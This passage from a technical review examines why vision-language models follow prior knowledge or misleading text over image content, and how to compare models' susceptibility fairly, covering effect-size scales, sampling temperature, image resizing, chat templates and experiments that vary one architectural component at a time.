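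To test whether the prior can cause an error, Fang and colleagues reworded captions without changing their meaning. One caption said that a girl was smelling a mushroom that a woman was "holding up to her __". For Qwen2.5, changing this to "holding in front of her __" lowered the prior for "nose" from 0.998 to 0.148, and the model's answer changed from "nose" to "face". They selected 500 pairs of captions to show that such changes occur, so the results don't show how often rewording would help. Rewording might also affect the answer in ways that don't involve the prior.

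### Text that contradicts the image

Models can also follow a text description that contradicts the image, as they did in a 2025 experiment by Deng and colleagues, cited by Fang and colleagues. How much they followed the text depended on its relevance, the order of the input and the size of the model.

*How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?* (2026) tests eight models from several developers on scientific figures and scores their resistance to being misled. Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked first, GPT-5.2 second and Phi-4 last, whether GPT-4o or Mistral Large 3 had written the test questions. But Gemini's lead over GPT-5.2 was 0.13 with GPT-4o's questions (0.93 against 0.80) and only 0.05 with Mistral's (0.91 against 0.86).

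It is difficult to establish whether models rely more on prior knowledge when the visual task is harder. In *CounterCount*, accuracy on altered pictures fell from 69% when the correct count was two to 20% when it was seven or more. Models also gave the familiar count for 73% of altered insects and other crawling creatures, compared with 9% of altered buildings. Thin legs are harder to see than chimneys, so models may fall back on prior knowledge when counting is hard. But the number of legs on a spider is also much better known than the number of chimneys on a cottage, so the prior knowledge itself may be stronger. Separating these explanations would require pictures of the same animals with larger or more widely spaced legs.

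### How training could set the balance

Zhou and colleagues argue that models have little reason to learn to inspect details if they can usually predict the answer from the question and the general scene. An invented example shows how weak the incentive can be. Suppose 999 of every 1,000 training pictures of birds show two legs and one shows three. A model that never looks at the legs can give "two" a probability of 99.9% every time. Its average training loss, the mean of $-\ln P(\text{correct answer})$, is then

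$$-(0.999 \ln 0.999 + 0.001 \ln 0.001) \approx 0.008$$

Learning to count the legs perfectly could reduce the loss by only 0.008 per question. If half the birds had three legs, the possible reduction would be $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, nearly 90 times as much.

*Beyond Perception Errors* (2026) shows that changing the training data changes the balance between prior knowledge and the image. It describes training two Qwen2.5-VL models on simple computer-drawn birds and normally four-legged animals with varying numbers of legs, then testing them on the VLMBias animals. Both models scored 0% on that test before the training.

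| Model | Trained on example answers | Trained by reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 34.6% | 23.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 21.8% | 22.2% |

The models could already count animals' legs almost perfectly in a version of the test where no familiar count could mislead them, so the improvement can't come simply from learning to count. The improvement was also smaller and less consistent on other VLMBias subjects, such as logos and flags. The training seems to have weakened one prior without teaching the models to examine images more closely in general.

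Zhou and colleagues achieved a larger gain, from 11.6% to 65.2%, by fine-tuning the 3-billion-parameter model on VLMBias pictures. They changed only the language model, so the encoder's vectors must already have been good enough to tell the pictures apart. But the model may have partly memorised the pictures, because the training set consisted of slightly altered copies of them.

Molmo-72B and Moondream-2B, whose developers trained them specifically to count, averaged 36% on VLMBias, about twice the score of the five leading models. The two groups also differ in many other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence about the effect of training.

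Other parts of the training could matter too:

- Text-only data teaches the language model that birds have two legs before it ever processes an image.
- With a frozen language model, the connector or added layers would have to supply a visual signal strong enough to override the prior.
- Preference tuning could strengthen the prior if raters reward answers that sound plausible without checking the picture, or weaken it if the rewards depend on unusual details.

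These are hypotheses. To test them, researchers would need to train versions of one model that differ only in how much plain text they are trained on, which parts are frozen, or what rewards are used, and then run all of them on edited pictures.

### Discriminating or blind?

Zhou and colleagues also degraded or removed the images for about 42,000 questions from 12 benchmarks. Their results help distinguish a model that rightly ignores a distracting picture from one that makes little use of pictures in general. The first three numeric columns show accuracy.

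| Model | Original image | Heaviest blur | No image | Answers unchanged in greyscale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 65.0% | 37.2% | 34.8% | 79.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 68.1% | 34.1% | 37.8% | 83.4% |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 54.7% | 34.8% | 34.2% | 89.6% |

Of the three models, LLaVA changed its answers least when the pictures lost their colour, probably because it makes less use of images rather than because it is more robust. Having the image raised its accuracy by only 20 points, compared with 30 for both Qwen models. This weaker use of images may also be why LLaVA models responded so little to coloured words in the experiment by Ide and colleagues.

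Four kinds of evidence help to separate a discriminating model from a blind one.

| Evidence | Discriminating model | Blind model |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question about the detail | Correct | Often wrong |
| Probe of the internal layers | Detail is readable | Detail may or may not be readable |
| Same detail in a task where it matters | Answer changes | Answer stays the same |
| Removing images from questions that need them | Large loss of accuracy | Small loss |

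Asking a model directly about the edited detail is a manipulation check, and it is more informative than a probe. When Vo and colleagues asked five models questions such as "Is this an animal with 4 legs?" about edited pictures, the models were right only 25% of the time, so they usually couldn't report the change even when asked about it. The third test is the most convincing because it shows whether the detail can affect an answer at all.

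For Gemma 4 E4B, the small model that resisted the printed ratings, one could ask what rating is printed on the photograph. The larger Gemma 4 31B did best of all 16 models on the altered pictures in *CounterCount*, which makes a general inability to see what is in an image less likely in that family, but E4B was not tested. For Llama 3.2, whose choices in the prisoner's dilemma were the same with kind and selfish pictures, one could show the same pictures and ask whether the person in them would make a good babysitter. If the answers depended on the behaviour shown, the model would have been right to disregard that behaviour in the game. If they didn't, the model probably never used the behaviour at all.

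## Putting models with different baselines and set-ups on one scale

Even if direct questions confirmed that Llama 3.2 recognises the kind and selfish people in Ong's pictures, comparing the size of its response with another model's would require a common scale. The six models in the prisoner's dilemma had very different baselines. Without a picture, Gemini 2.0 Flash defected in all 200 answers and Claude 3.5 Haiku in none. The models also ran at different temperatures and received the pictures through different software. Llama 3.2 shows the smallest content effect on every scale, but the order of the other five depends on the scale used.

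### One experiment, three rankings

The table expresses the content effect in three ways. Apart from the published values of Cohen's d, the figures are new calculations from the averages and standard deviations Ong reports. The 95% intervals treat the pictures as a sample of all the pictures of that kind Ong could have used.

| Model | Difference in points (95% interval) | Cohen's d, published | Cohen's d, recalculated | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
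|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixtral-12B | 10.1 (4.0 to 16.2) | 1.24 | 0.87 | 1.6 (1.2 to 2.1) |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 8.6 (5.3 to 11.9) | 1.97 | 1.37 | 1.5 (1.3 to 1.7) |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 5.4 (2.9 to 7.8) | 1.63 | 1.16 | 4.6 (2.7 to 7.8) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 5.0 (0.1 to 10.0) | 0.75 | 0.53 | 2.7 (1.1 to 6.8) |
| GPT-4o | 1.3 (0.6 to 2.0) | 1.31 | 0.93 | 5.2 (2.4 to 11) |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 0.05 (−4.4 to 4.5) | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.0 (0.8 to 1.3) |

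The most susceptible model is Pixtral when measured in percentage points, Qwen2.5-VL when measured by Cohen's d, and GPT-4o when measured by odds ratio. Qwen2.5-VL ranks fifth by odds ratio.

For GPT-4o, the odds of defecting were 0.63 to 199.37 with the kind pictures and 3.21 to 196.79 with the selfish ones, an odds ratio of 5.2. For Qwen2.5-VL, they rose from 59.57 to 140.43 to 76.79 to 123.21, a ratio of 1.5. The difference in percentage points is most useful for counting changed decisions. In 1,000 decisions, selfish pictures would add about 101 defections for Pixtral and 13 for GPT-4o. But if each defection were a serious accident, GPT-4o's rise from 3 to 16 in 1,000 could matter more than one would expect from the small difference.

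The recalculated values of Cohen's d use the averages $\bar{x}$ and standard deviations $s$ for the two kinds of picture:

$$d = \frac{\bar{x}_{\text{selfish}} - \bar{x}_{\text{kind}}}{\sqrt{(s_{\text{selfish}}^2 + s_{\text{kind}}^2)/2}}$$

For Qwen2.5-VL, this formula gives 17.22/12.61 = 1.37, but the published value is 1.97. The published values for all five affected models are about 1.4 times what the formula gives. That factor is close to $\sqrt{2}$, which would result from converting a t value to d using the number of pictures of one kind instead of the total, though other mistakes could also produce it. The factor is nearly the same for every model, so correcting the values leaves the ranking unchanged.

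Cohen's d also depends on how many answers the experimenter collects per picture. Some of the spread among pictures is due to chance, and this part grows when there are fewer answers. With 20 answers per picture instead of 200, Qwen2.5-VL's d would be about 0.7, even though the pictures would influence the model just as much. Values of d from experiments with different numbers of answers per picture are therefore not comparable.

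Changing the scale doesn't always change which model is more affected. In the sentiment test by Yoshida and colleagues, the misleading emoji lowered Llama 3.2's accuracy by about twice as many percentage points as Qwen2.5-VL's. It also divided the odds of a correct answer by 3.0 for Llama 3.2 and by 1.6 for Qwen2.5-VL.

### Significant for one model, not for another

Sorting models by p-value can be misleading, as the coloured payoff tables show. Swapping the colours had a statistically significant effect on Qwen2.5-VL (408 against 463 defections in 1,000) but not on Claude (17 against 21), even though the odds ratios are nearly identical.

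| Model | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.49 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 1.24 | 0.65 to 2.37 |

Claude's interval is much wider because it rests on only 38 defections. At the same rates, the difference would have been significant only with about 9,000 answers per table. The data are compatible with no effect of colour on Claude, and also with a larger effect than on Qwen2.5-VL.

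A result that is significant for one model and not for another doesn't establish that the models differ. When the colours were swapped, Qwen2.5-VL's defection rate rose by 5.5 points and Llama 3.2's by 1.8, a difference of 3.7 points with a 95% interval from about −2.4 to 9.8. Ong's colour experiment therefore gives no good evidence that Llama 3.2 is less sensitive to colour than Qwen2.5-VL.

For the pictures of people, Llama 3.2's content effect was about 8.6 points smaller than Qwen2.5-VL's and about 10 points smaller than Pixtral's, and chance would not readily explain either difference. It was 5.0 points smaller than Gemini's, with an interval from about −1.6 to 11.6. Llama may well be less susceptible than Gemini, but it would take more pictures to show this.

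To show that a model is unaffected, an experimenter has to rule out effects large enough to matter. In an *equivalence test*, the experimenter chooses the largest effect that would be negligible, then checks whether the whole 90% interval for the measured effect lies within that margin. For Llama 3.2 and the pictures of people, the interval runs from about −3.7 to 3.8 points, so Llama passes with a margin of 5 points but fails with a margin of 3. An effect the size of GPT-4o's (1.3 points) remains possible.

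### When a model nearly always gives the same answer

A rate of 0% or 100% can move in only one direction. Ong acknowledges that several models were close to these limits, that the resulting skewed counts fit the t-test's assumptions poorly, and that the study may have missed real effects. GPT-4o, for example, defected in only 19 of 6,000 answers with the kind pictures and 93 of 5,800 with the selfish ones.

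A *ceiling effect* also appears in the results of Yoshida and colleagues. Phi-3.5 classified 90.9% of sentences correctly without an image, so a helpful emoji could add at most 9.1 points. The helpful emoji added 8.9 points and the misleading one removed 74.5, so the misleading emoji seems about eight times as powerful in percentage points. But the helpful emoji multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 50, and the misleading one divided them by about 50. The estimate for the helpful emoji is imprecise because it rests on three or four remaining errors. Still, the apparent imbalance comes largely from the ceiling.

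Odds ratios also have a problem when a rate is 0% or 100%. Claude defected in none of its 200 answers without a picture, so its baseline odds are zero and the odds ratio is undefined. The true rate may not be zero, though. If it were 1.5%, 200 answers would still contain no defections about 5% of the time. Claude's rate with the kind pictures was 1.6%, so they may not have affected Claude at all.

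Shifts in numerical ratings are also hard to compare across models, because their size depends on each model's baseline. *Don't Look at the Numbers* (Shalankin, 2026) ranked models partly by the average distance between their scores for marked and unmarked photographs. A model that gave every unmarked photograph a 5 and exactly copied the six numbers printed on the marked ones would have an average shift of 3.0 points. If it gave unmarked photographs an 8, the same copying would produce an average shift of 3.7 points.

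### Temperature changes the baseline and the effect

Ong had raised the temperature to 1.3 for GPT-4o and Gemini and left it at 0.7 for the three open models. With only two options, whose scores are $z_D$ and $z_C$, the formula for a model's probabilities reduces to

$$\ln\frac{p_D}{p_C} = \frac{z_D - z_C}{T}$$

Suppose that D scores 4 units lower than C and that a picture raises D's score by 1 unit.

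| Temperature | Defections without the picture | With the picture | Difference | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.3% | 1.4% | 1.0 points | 4.2 |
| 1.3 | 4.4% | 9.1% | 4.6 points | 2.2 |

The picture changes the scores in exactly the same way in both rows. The higher temperature makes the effect look more than four times as large when measured in percentage points, but about half as large when measured as an odds ratio. For a model that starts at 50%, the higher temperature shrinks both measures.

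When a model chooses between only two answers, multiplying the logarithm of the odds ratio by the temperature gives the change in scores. In the example, both rows give 1. Ong's averages give about 2.1 units for GPT-4o, 1.5 for Claude, 1.3 for Gemini, 0.33 for Pixtral, 0.27 for Qwen2.5-VL and almost 0 for Llama 3.2. GPT-4o's high temperature made its odds ratio smaller, so it can't explain why that ratio is the largest.

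These figures are rough because the calculation uses rates averaged over pictures with different effects, and some software discards improbable answers before sampling. A unit of score may also mean something different in each model. But the figures show how much Ong's choice of temperature mattered. At a temperature of 0.7, GPT-4o would probably have defected about three times in nearly 6,000 answers with selfish pictures and not at all with kind ones, so it would have looked immune to the pictures.

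Ong doesn't specify whether the runs without a picture used the final temperatures or the settings before the increase. If Gemini's runs without a picture used a lower temperature, some of its apparent presence effect, a drop from 100% without a picture to 92% with the kind pictures, could be due to the temperature and not to the pictures.

With open models, researchers can avoid sampling by reading the probabilities directly, as Yoshida and colleagues did. If a commercial interface doesn't provide probabilities, running every model at the same temperature removes one difference between them, but their baselines will still differ.

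### The same file can become a different input

Six models sent the same picture may process different versions of it, because commercial interfaces often resize pictures first and the rules vary between models. OpenAI and Anthropic document their rules in enough detail to calculate what happens to an image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, the size of Ong's pictures, and to one of Shalankin's street photographs, which is 2,048 pixels square with lettering in a 100-pixel font.

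| Model and setting | Tokens for the 1,024-pixel picture | Font size in the photograph after resizing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, default | 765 | 38 pixels |
| GPT-6 Astra, high detail | 1,229 | 78 pixels |
| GPT-6 Astra, default | 1,229 | 100 pixels |
| Current Claude models, standard resolution | 1,369 | About 53 pixels |
| Current Claude models, high resolution | 1,369 | About 94 pixels |

GPT-4o received Ong's pictures at 768 by 768 pixels. Claude 3.5 Haiku probably received them at full size, because under the 2025 rules in Anthropic's documentation, only images longer than 1,568 pixels or larger than about 1,600 tokens were shrunk. The difference in resolution hardly matters for recognising a selfish person, but it could determine whether a model can read a small printed rating. A model that seems resistant to the images might therefore have received a blurrier copy.

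Token counts are a poor guide to the amount of visual information, since companies also use them for billing. GPT-6 Astra covers the 1,024-pixel picture with 1,024 patches, and OpenAI then multiplies that number by 1.2. OpenAI would bill 25,501 tokens for the same picture on GPT-4o mini, 33 times as many as on GPT-4o, although both models resize pictures by the same rules.

Settings that experimenters seldom report can also change the input. Google's Gemini 3 models use about 1,120 tokens for an image by default and between 280 and 2,240 at other settings. In *Vision*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a user sent GPT-4o the same small image with five words of text in three different ways and was billed for 97, 241 and 267 tokens. Ong tested the same version of GPT-4o but doesn't describe how the pictures were attached.

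The order of picture and text may also matter. Anthropic's *Vision* guide recommends placing the picture before the text, while a code sample in Google's *Image understanding* places the text first, so an experimenter who followed both would present the task in two different orders. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* explains that for Llama 3.2 the question must come after the image, because the cross-attention layers let text tokens attend only to an image that precedes them. If Ong placed the picture after the question, Llama's question tokens could not have used it, and a weak content effect would be unsurprising. Ong's description of the experiment doesn't mention the order.

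### Did Llama 3.2 receive the rules?

Ong put the payoffs in the *system message*, a block of instructions that comes before the user's text. The user message contained only a note that there were no prior rounds and a request to choose C or D. A *chat template* combines these messages into the single text that a model reads, and Llama 3.2's original template was not designed for a system message and an image together.

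A maintainer confirmed this in mylesgoose's *Chat template problem*, a discussion on the model-sharing site Hugging Face shortly after the release. The maintainer also acknowledged that last-minute changes had left two mismatched template files in the release. One version stops with an error if the input contains both a system message and an image.

pcuenq's *Update chat template* later changed the template for the 90-billion-parameter version to let users include a system message alongside an image, though a reply from Meta's organisation on the site still advised against this unless the model is using tools. A second proposal by pcuenq makes the same change for the 11-billion-parameter version that Ong tested.

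Ong might have used the changed template, moved the rules into the user message, or assembled the text another way. Any of these would have given Llama 3.2 a somewhat different task from the other models. If the software silently dropped the system message, Llama would have chosen between C and D without the payoffs in its prompt. The prompt would then have contained little to connect kindness with C, which could explain the missing content effect.

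Llama's template accepts a system message when there is no image, so Llama might also have received the rules only when there was no picture. Its lower defection rate with a picture would then not be a presence effect. Ong's results don't show that this happened. Printing the exact text that reached the model would show whether it did, and so would asking Llama, with a picture attached, how much a player loses if both choose D.

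### Versions and unusable answers

Names such as "Claude" or "Qwen3-VL-8B" can refer to different versions and set-ups. Ong gives dated versions for GPT-4o and Claude, which makes the results easier to interpret, but Anthropic's current list of models that accept images no longer includes Claude 3.5 Haiku. Shalankin's two Qwen3-VL models differ in more than size. The larger is the "Instruct" version, accessed through the commercial service OpenRouter, and the smaller is the "Thinking" version, run locally.

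Upgrading a model can change both the resolution of the images it receives and how it responds to a prompt. According to Anthropic's announcement, Claude Opus 4.7 accepts images with more than three times as many pixels as earlier Claude models. It also follows instructions more literally, so old prompts can produce unexpected results. OpenAI's default limit is 2,500 patches per image for GPT-5.4 and 10,000 for GPT-5.5, so code that relies on the default will give the model large images at a higher resolution after the upgrade.

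Some models also refuse to answer or reply in the wrong format. Suppose a model shown a selfish picture defects 100 times, cooperates 80 times and refuses 20 times. Its defection rate is 50% if the total includes refusals and 56% if it doesn't. If the model never refuses when shown kind pictures, the choice of whether to include refusals could by itself create or hide a content effect of about 6 percentage points.

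Ong asked models to put the letter between two tags but doesn't explain how the analysis treated replies that didn't do this. In the colour experiment, the counts of C and D add up to 1,000 in all 12 conditions. Either the six models gave a usable answer all 12,000 times, which is possible with such a simple format, or Ong repeated or reclassified the unusable ones.

### A minimum protocol

A fair comparison needs at least four conditions: no picture, a noise image, a neutral picture and the pictures of interest. The noise image matters because removing the picture can also change other parts of the set-up. Without a picture, Llama 3.2 works like the text-only Llama 3.1 and may handle the system message differently. A noise image keeps the message format and the active layers the same as with a real picture.

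The manipulation check should use the same pictures at the same size in a separate conversation, so that a question about kindness doesn't influence the game. Dropping the pictures each model misreads would leave the models with different sets, so it is better to report the effect for all pictures first and then for those that every model recognises.

An experiment also needs several wordings of its prompt. When Ong removed the written explanation of the coloured table, Pixtral's defections fell from 30 to 4 in 1,000 when cooperation was green and from 123 to 81 when defection was green. The effect of colour shrank from 9.3 to 7.7 percentage points, but the odds ratio grew from 4.5 to 22 (interval about 8 to 60). Neither prompt is the correct one, so a conclusion about Pixtral should hold for both.

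Using several sets of pictures tests *measurement invariance*, the requirement in psychology that a test measure the same thing in the same way in every group. Claude Haiku's jump from mild to extreme susceptibility between two page layouts suggests that a test with a single layout does not meet this requirement. Ong's data could also be used to check whether the pictures that make Qwen2.5-VL defect most tend to do the same to Pixtral, as they should if the test measures one common tendency. If the two models respond to entirely different pictures, one may be reacting to selfishness and the other to drawing style, and ranking them on a single scale would make little sense.

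The analysis should treat pictures as a *random factor*, meaning a sample from a larger population of possible pictures. Counting all 12,000 of Llama 3.2's answers as independent would give an interval of about 1.5 points on either side of its content effect. The correct interval for generalizing to new pictures is three times as wide, because 200 answers to one picture provide much information about that picture but little about others.

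Ong's main test handles this correctly by using one total per picture. It also pairs each kind picture with a selfish one, which would improve precision if the two shared a style or setting, but the pairs apparently had little in common. For Pixtral, the differences within pairs have a standard deviation of 33.0, exactly what unrelated pictures would produce. Editing a single scene to show the same person being kind or selfish would give better pairs.

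A statistical model for the whole experiment could be

$$\ln\frac{p_{mi}}{1-p_{mi}} = \alpha_m + \beta_m x_i + u_i + v_{mi}$$

where $p_{mi}$ is the probability that model $m$ defects with picture $i$, and $x_i$ is 1 for a selfish picture and 0 for a kind one. The term $\alpha_m$ is the model's level with kind pictures, and $\beta_m$ is its content effect. The random terms $u_i$ and $v_{mi}$ allow a picture to affect all models alike or one model in particular. Whether the models differ in susceptibility is then the question of whether $\beta_m$ differs between them, which statisticians call a *model-by-image interaction*. Six separate p-values don't answer it.

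Even the result of this test depends on the scale. In percentage points, Qwen2.5-VL's content effect exceeds GPT-4o's by 7.3, with a rough interval from 4 to 11. On the scale of the equation, GPT-4o's odds ratio is 3.5 times Qwen2.5-VL's, with an interval from 1.6 to 7.6. Both interactions are statistically significant, but they have opposite signs. Researchers therefore need to choose a scale before they see the results, explain their choice, and report the raw rates so that others can use a different scale. A finding that one model has a larger content effect than another is much safer if it holds on every reasonable scale.

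Adding pictures usually reduces uncertainty more than collecting more answers per picture. Ong's 30 kind pictures with 200 answers each gave 6,000 answers in total. Using 60 kind pictures with 100 answers each would keep the same total but make the uncertainty in Qwen2.5-VL's average about a fifth smaller. With 200 answers per picture, an experiment would need about 73 pictures of each type to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference in content effect between Qwen2.5-VL and Llama 3.2.

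## Whether a difference between models can be traced to architecture

Even if a careful test confirmed that pictures of kindness and selfishness change Llama 3.2's choices less than those of Qwen2.5-VL or Pixtral, it wouldn't show why. The three models have different encoders, fusion methods and language models, and their developers trained them on different data in different ways. Comparing finished models can't separate these influences, but experiments that change one part at a time could. A small experiment of this kind would take about 2,900 GPU-hours (hours of computing on one graphics processor).

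### Three open models side by side

Three of the models Ong tested have published designs. The table draws on Meta's descriptions of Llama 3.2, Graphcore's walk-through of the same model, Alibaba's *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) and Mistral's *Pixtral 12B* (2024).

| | Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Pixtral-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision encoder | Meta's own; combines the outputs of several layers | Alibaba's own; 28 of 32 layers attend only within small windows | Mistral's own; 400 million parameters |
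| Fusion | Cross-attention in eight added layers | Token insertion, four patches per token | Token insertion, one patch per token |
| Image vectors for one of Ong's pictures | Up to 6,400, outside the input sequence | 1,369 | 4,160 |
| Language model | Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | Qwen2.5, 7 billion | Mistral Nemo, 12 billion |
| Training data | 6 billion image-text pairs | About 4.1 trillion tokens of varied material | Documents that mix images and text |
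| Tuning | Vision side only | Supervised fine-tuning | Instruction tuning |

Meta kept Llama's language model frozen. Alibaba trained all of Qwen2.5-VL's parts together after the encoder had been pretrained separately, according to *A failure of Imagination* (2026).

The token counts are calculated for an image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. Qwen2.5-VL resizes each side to 1,036 pixels, the nearest multiple of 28, and merges each block of four patches into one token, which leaves 37 rows of 37 tokens. Pixtral keeps all 64 rows of 64 patches and adds a marker token after each row. The same image therefore takes up about three times as many positions in Pixtral's input as in Qwen2.5-VL's.

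That could explain why adding any picture changed Pixtral's defection rate by 31 points, compared with about 6 for Qwen2.5-VL and 7 for Llama 3.2. But Pixtral is also the only one of the three with Mistral's encoder, language model and training data, and any of these could explain the result equally well.

Training data could also explain a difference between models. When Alibaba selected web pages for Qwen2.5-VL, it gave higher scores to pages whose images added to the text instead of just decorating it. Such pages contain few irrelevant images, so a model trained on them may have little chance to learn to ignore such images. This might be why Ong's pictures affected Qwen2.5-VL, though Mistral and Meta may have filtered their data in similar ways.

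### Too many explanations for six results

A simple equation shows how little six models can reveal. Let $y_m$ be the content effect for model $m$, and let $x_{mk}$ be 1 if the model has feature $k$ and 0 if it doesn't:

$$y_m = a + b_1x_{m1} + b_2x_{m2} + \dots + b_6x_{m6}$$

Ong's experiment supplies six values of $y_m$, but the equation has seven unknowns, so it can't have a unique solution.

The effects of features that only Llama 3.2 has are especially hard to separate. Llama's content effect is about 6.0 percentage points below the average of the other five models. If all six features belonged to Llama alone, the data would determine only that $b_1$ to $b_6$ add up to −6.0. The results would fit equally well if cross-attention accounted for the whole difference, if the frozen language model did, or if cross-attention made the model 4 points more susceptible and the frozen language model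 made it 10 points less susceptible.

The equation also requires the values of $x_{mk}$, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google haven't published the designs of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash in enough detail to determine them. GPT-4o's response to the pictures would count against the idea that cross-attention protects a model if GPT-4o used cross-attention, but would fit that idea if it used token insertion. Without the closed models, only three remain, and each differs from the other two in several ways.

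A difference may also come from the test itself. In Mistral's comparison, Llama 3.2 scored 14.8% on ChartQA, a set of questions about charts, and Pixtral scored 81.8%. Much of the gap arose because Llama often formatted its answers in a way that the strict marking rejected. With the loosest marking, Llama scored 78.5% and Pixtral 82.0%, although Mistral warns that this marking also accepts some wrong answers. Someone who saw only the strict scores could have blamed the gap on Llama's cross-attention. Llama's lack of response to Ong's pictures might also come from the test, if Llama's chat template dropped the rules of the game.

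### Related models are not independent evidence

Testing more models helps less than their number suggests, because models from one family tend to behave alike. Suppose an experiment includes $n$ models in families of $k$, and the results within a family have a correlation of $\rho$. The number of independent models that would give equally precise information about the average is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

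Twelve models in three families of four, with a correlation of 0.8 within each family, provide about as much evidence as 3.5 independent models. Shalankin's six models have the same problem, since five of them are Qwen or Gemma models.

Models from different companies can be related too. According to *VTCBench* (2025), a test of reading long texts from images, the encoder of Moonshot AI's Kimi-VL started as a SigLIP encoder, Qwen3-VL uses SigLIP 2, and GLM-4.1V is similar in structure to Qwen2.5-VL, which comes from a different developer. Gemma 3, Idefics2 and mPLUG-Owl3 also have SigLIP encoders, while LLaVA-OneVision and InternVL3 use Qwen language models. If all the models with SigLIP encoders reacted alike, the encoder might be the reason, so their results wouldn't independently confirm some other explanation.

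Models are also linked by their training data. The developers of many open models use the same public collections, and a dataset filtered with a CLIP model can pass on that model's tendency to be swayed by written words.

Comparing successive generations of one model family doesn't isolate the effect of a single component. Hong and Quan found that Qwen2.5-VL often made up answers about blank images, while Qwen3-VL almost never did. According to *Not All Error Yields to Scale* (2026), Alibaba had switched to SigLIP 2 between the two versions and added DeepStack, which feeds features from several depths of the encoder into the language model. The patches also grew from 14 to 16 pixels, so an image 896 pixels square takes up 784 tokens instead of 1,024. The language model and its training changed too. Any of these changes could have reduced the made-up answers.

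### Training versions that differ in one part

The most direct way to test a component is to train two models that differ only in that component. Laurençon and colleagues did this while developing Idefics2. Replacing the language model Llama-1-7B with Mistral-7B raised the average benchmark score by 5.1 points, and replacing a CLIP vision encoder with SigLIP raised it by 3.3. They conclude that the quality of the language model matters more than that of the vision encoder.

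However, the encoder comparison also changed the image resolution. CLIP received images 224 pixels wide and SigLIP received images 384 pixels wide, which may account for part of the gain. The sizes of the two upgrades are also hard to compare. Mistral-7B had beaten the older language model by 25 points on a test of general knowledge, while SigLIP had beaten CLIP by 5 points on a test of image classification. A different pair of encoders or language models might have reversed the conclusion.

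Alibaba's *Qwen-VL* (2023) describes a narrower change, to the attention inside the vision encoder. Restricting most layers to small windows made training on large images more than twice as fast but significantly increased the training loss, so the developers kept full attention. Two years later, they used windows in most layers of Qwen2.5-VL's encoder. A disadvantage measured in one model doesn't show which design is best in a successor whose encoder and training have changed in other ways.

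This approach assumes that the training recipe suits both versions equally well. When Westerhoff and colleagues put a more robust encoder into LLaVA without adjusting the settings, the resulting model performed worse even on images without misleading text. The approach also assumes that results from small models apply to larger ones.

Small models make repeated experiments practical. *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?* (2026) describes models that have no separate vision encoder. A single linear layer converts patches of 32 by 32 pixels into vectors, and the language model does all further processing. The four model sizes range from 158 million to 1.04 billion parameters, not counting the word vectors. The researchers could therefore measure how much the models gained from images after every billion training tokens, and repeat training with deliberate changes. Testing such models with irrelevant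 pictures would show whether visual bias can arise without a pretrained encoder.

### Changing a trained model from the inside

Researchers can also leave the training alone and alter one part of a finished model. In Llama 3.2, for example, they could multiply the image's contribution in the cross-attention layers by a number $\lambda$:

$$\text{output} = \mathbf{a}_{\text{text}} + \lambda\,\mathbf{c}_{\text{image}}$$

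Setting $\lambda = 1$ leaves the model unchanged, setting $\lambda = 0$ in all eight layers removes the picture's influence, and values above 1 amplify it. The researchers would measure the content effect at each value and check that the model still answered questions about the pictures accurately. If a content effect appeared at $\lambda = 1.5$ and those answers stayed accurate, a weak image signal would be a good explanation for Llama's original result.

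Token insertion allows a similar change. Adding $\ln\lambda$ to every image token's attention score multiplies the ratio of image weight to text weight by $\lambda$. With $\lambda = 2$, the image's share rises as much as if it had twice as many tokens.

The main assumption is that the later layers can handle the altered vectors. At high values of $\lambda$, they would receive inputs unlike any in training, and the answers might change only because the model's processing has been disrupted. Amplifying the signal from a noise image by the same factor would help to check for this.

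Such an experiment would show what cross-attention does in Llama, but not by itself why Llama differs from Qwen2.5-VL. It also requires access to the model's internal values. Ong didn't have this access to the closed models when masking visual tokens, and also excluded Qwen2.5-VL because its encoder uses windowed attention.

Böhle and colleagues added cross-attention to a frozen Qwen2.5-VL, an internal change that also involved training. They have released trained models, so a first test of whether the fusion method affects susceptibility could start without new training. However, comparing a single pair of models would not show how much the results might vary between training runs.

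### Comparing a model before and after a training stage

If developers release versions of a model from several points in training, researchers can run the same test on each. Gavrikov and colleagues did this with LLaVA-1.5 and found that instruction tuning hardly changed its preference for shape over texture. Idefics2 would also suit this kind of comparison, because Laurençon and colleagues released its base, instruction-tuned and chat versions.

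A training stage often changes several things at once, though. During Idefics2's instruction tuning, each picture was turned into five images (the original and four enlarged crops), which raised the number of visual tokens from 64 to 320. A difference between the base and tuned versions could therefore come from the instructions or from training on the crops. Testing both versions without crops would give them the same input, but the tuned version would still have been trained on crops.

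Both versions must also be able to do the task. Base models often don't follow instructions to choose between C and D, so a missing content effect might only mean that their answers have little to do with the question. Comparing the probabilities of C and D, and checking that the model responds sensibly to changed payoffs, would reduce this problem.

This method can show that a stage changed a particular model's susceptibility, but not that the same stage would have that effect on a model with a different encoder or fusion method.

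### The cost of a two-by-two experiment

Testing one component at a time can mislead when that component's effect depends on another. In the Idefics2 experiments, for example, the better fusion method depended on whether the pretrained parts were frozen.

Encoders and language models can also interact in ways that average scores don't show. In *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models*, the encoder I-JEPA averaged 36.5% across benchmarks with a Qwen2.5 language model and 36.6% with Qwen3. But on questions about whether an object was in the picture, it scored 72.3% with Qwen2.5 and 83.0% with Qwen3.

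In a *two-by-two design*, researchers train models with every combination of two options for two components. For example, combining CLIP or SigLIP as the encoder with token insertion or cross-attention as the fusion method gives four kinds of model. Training each kind five times, with different random seeds, takes 20 runs.

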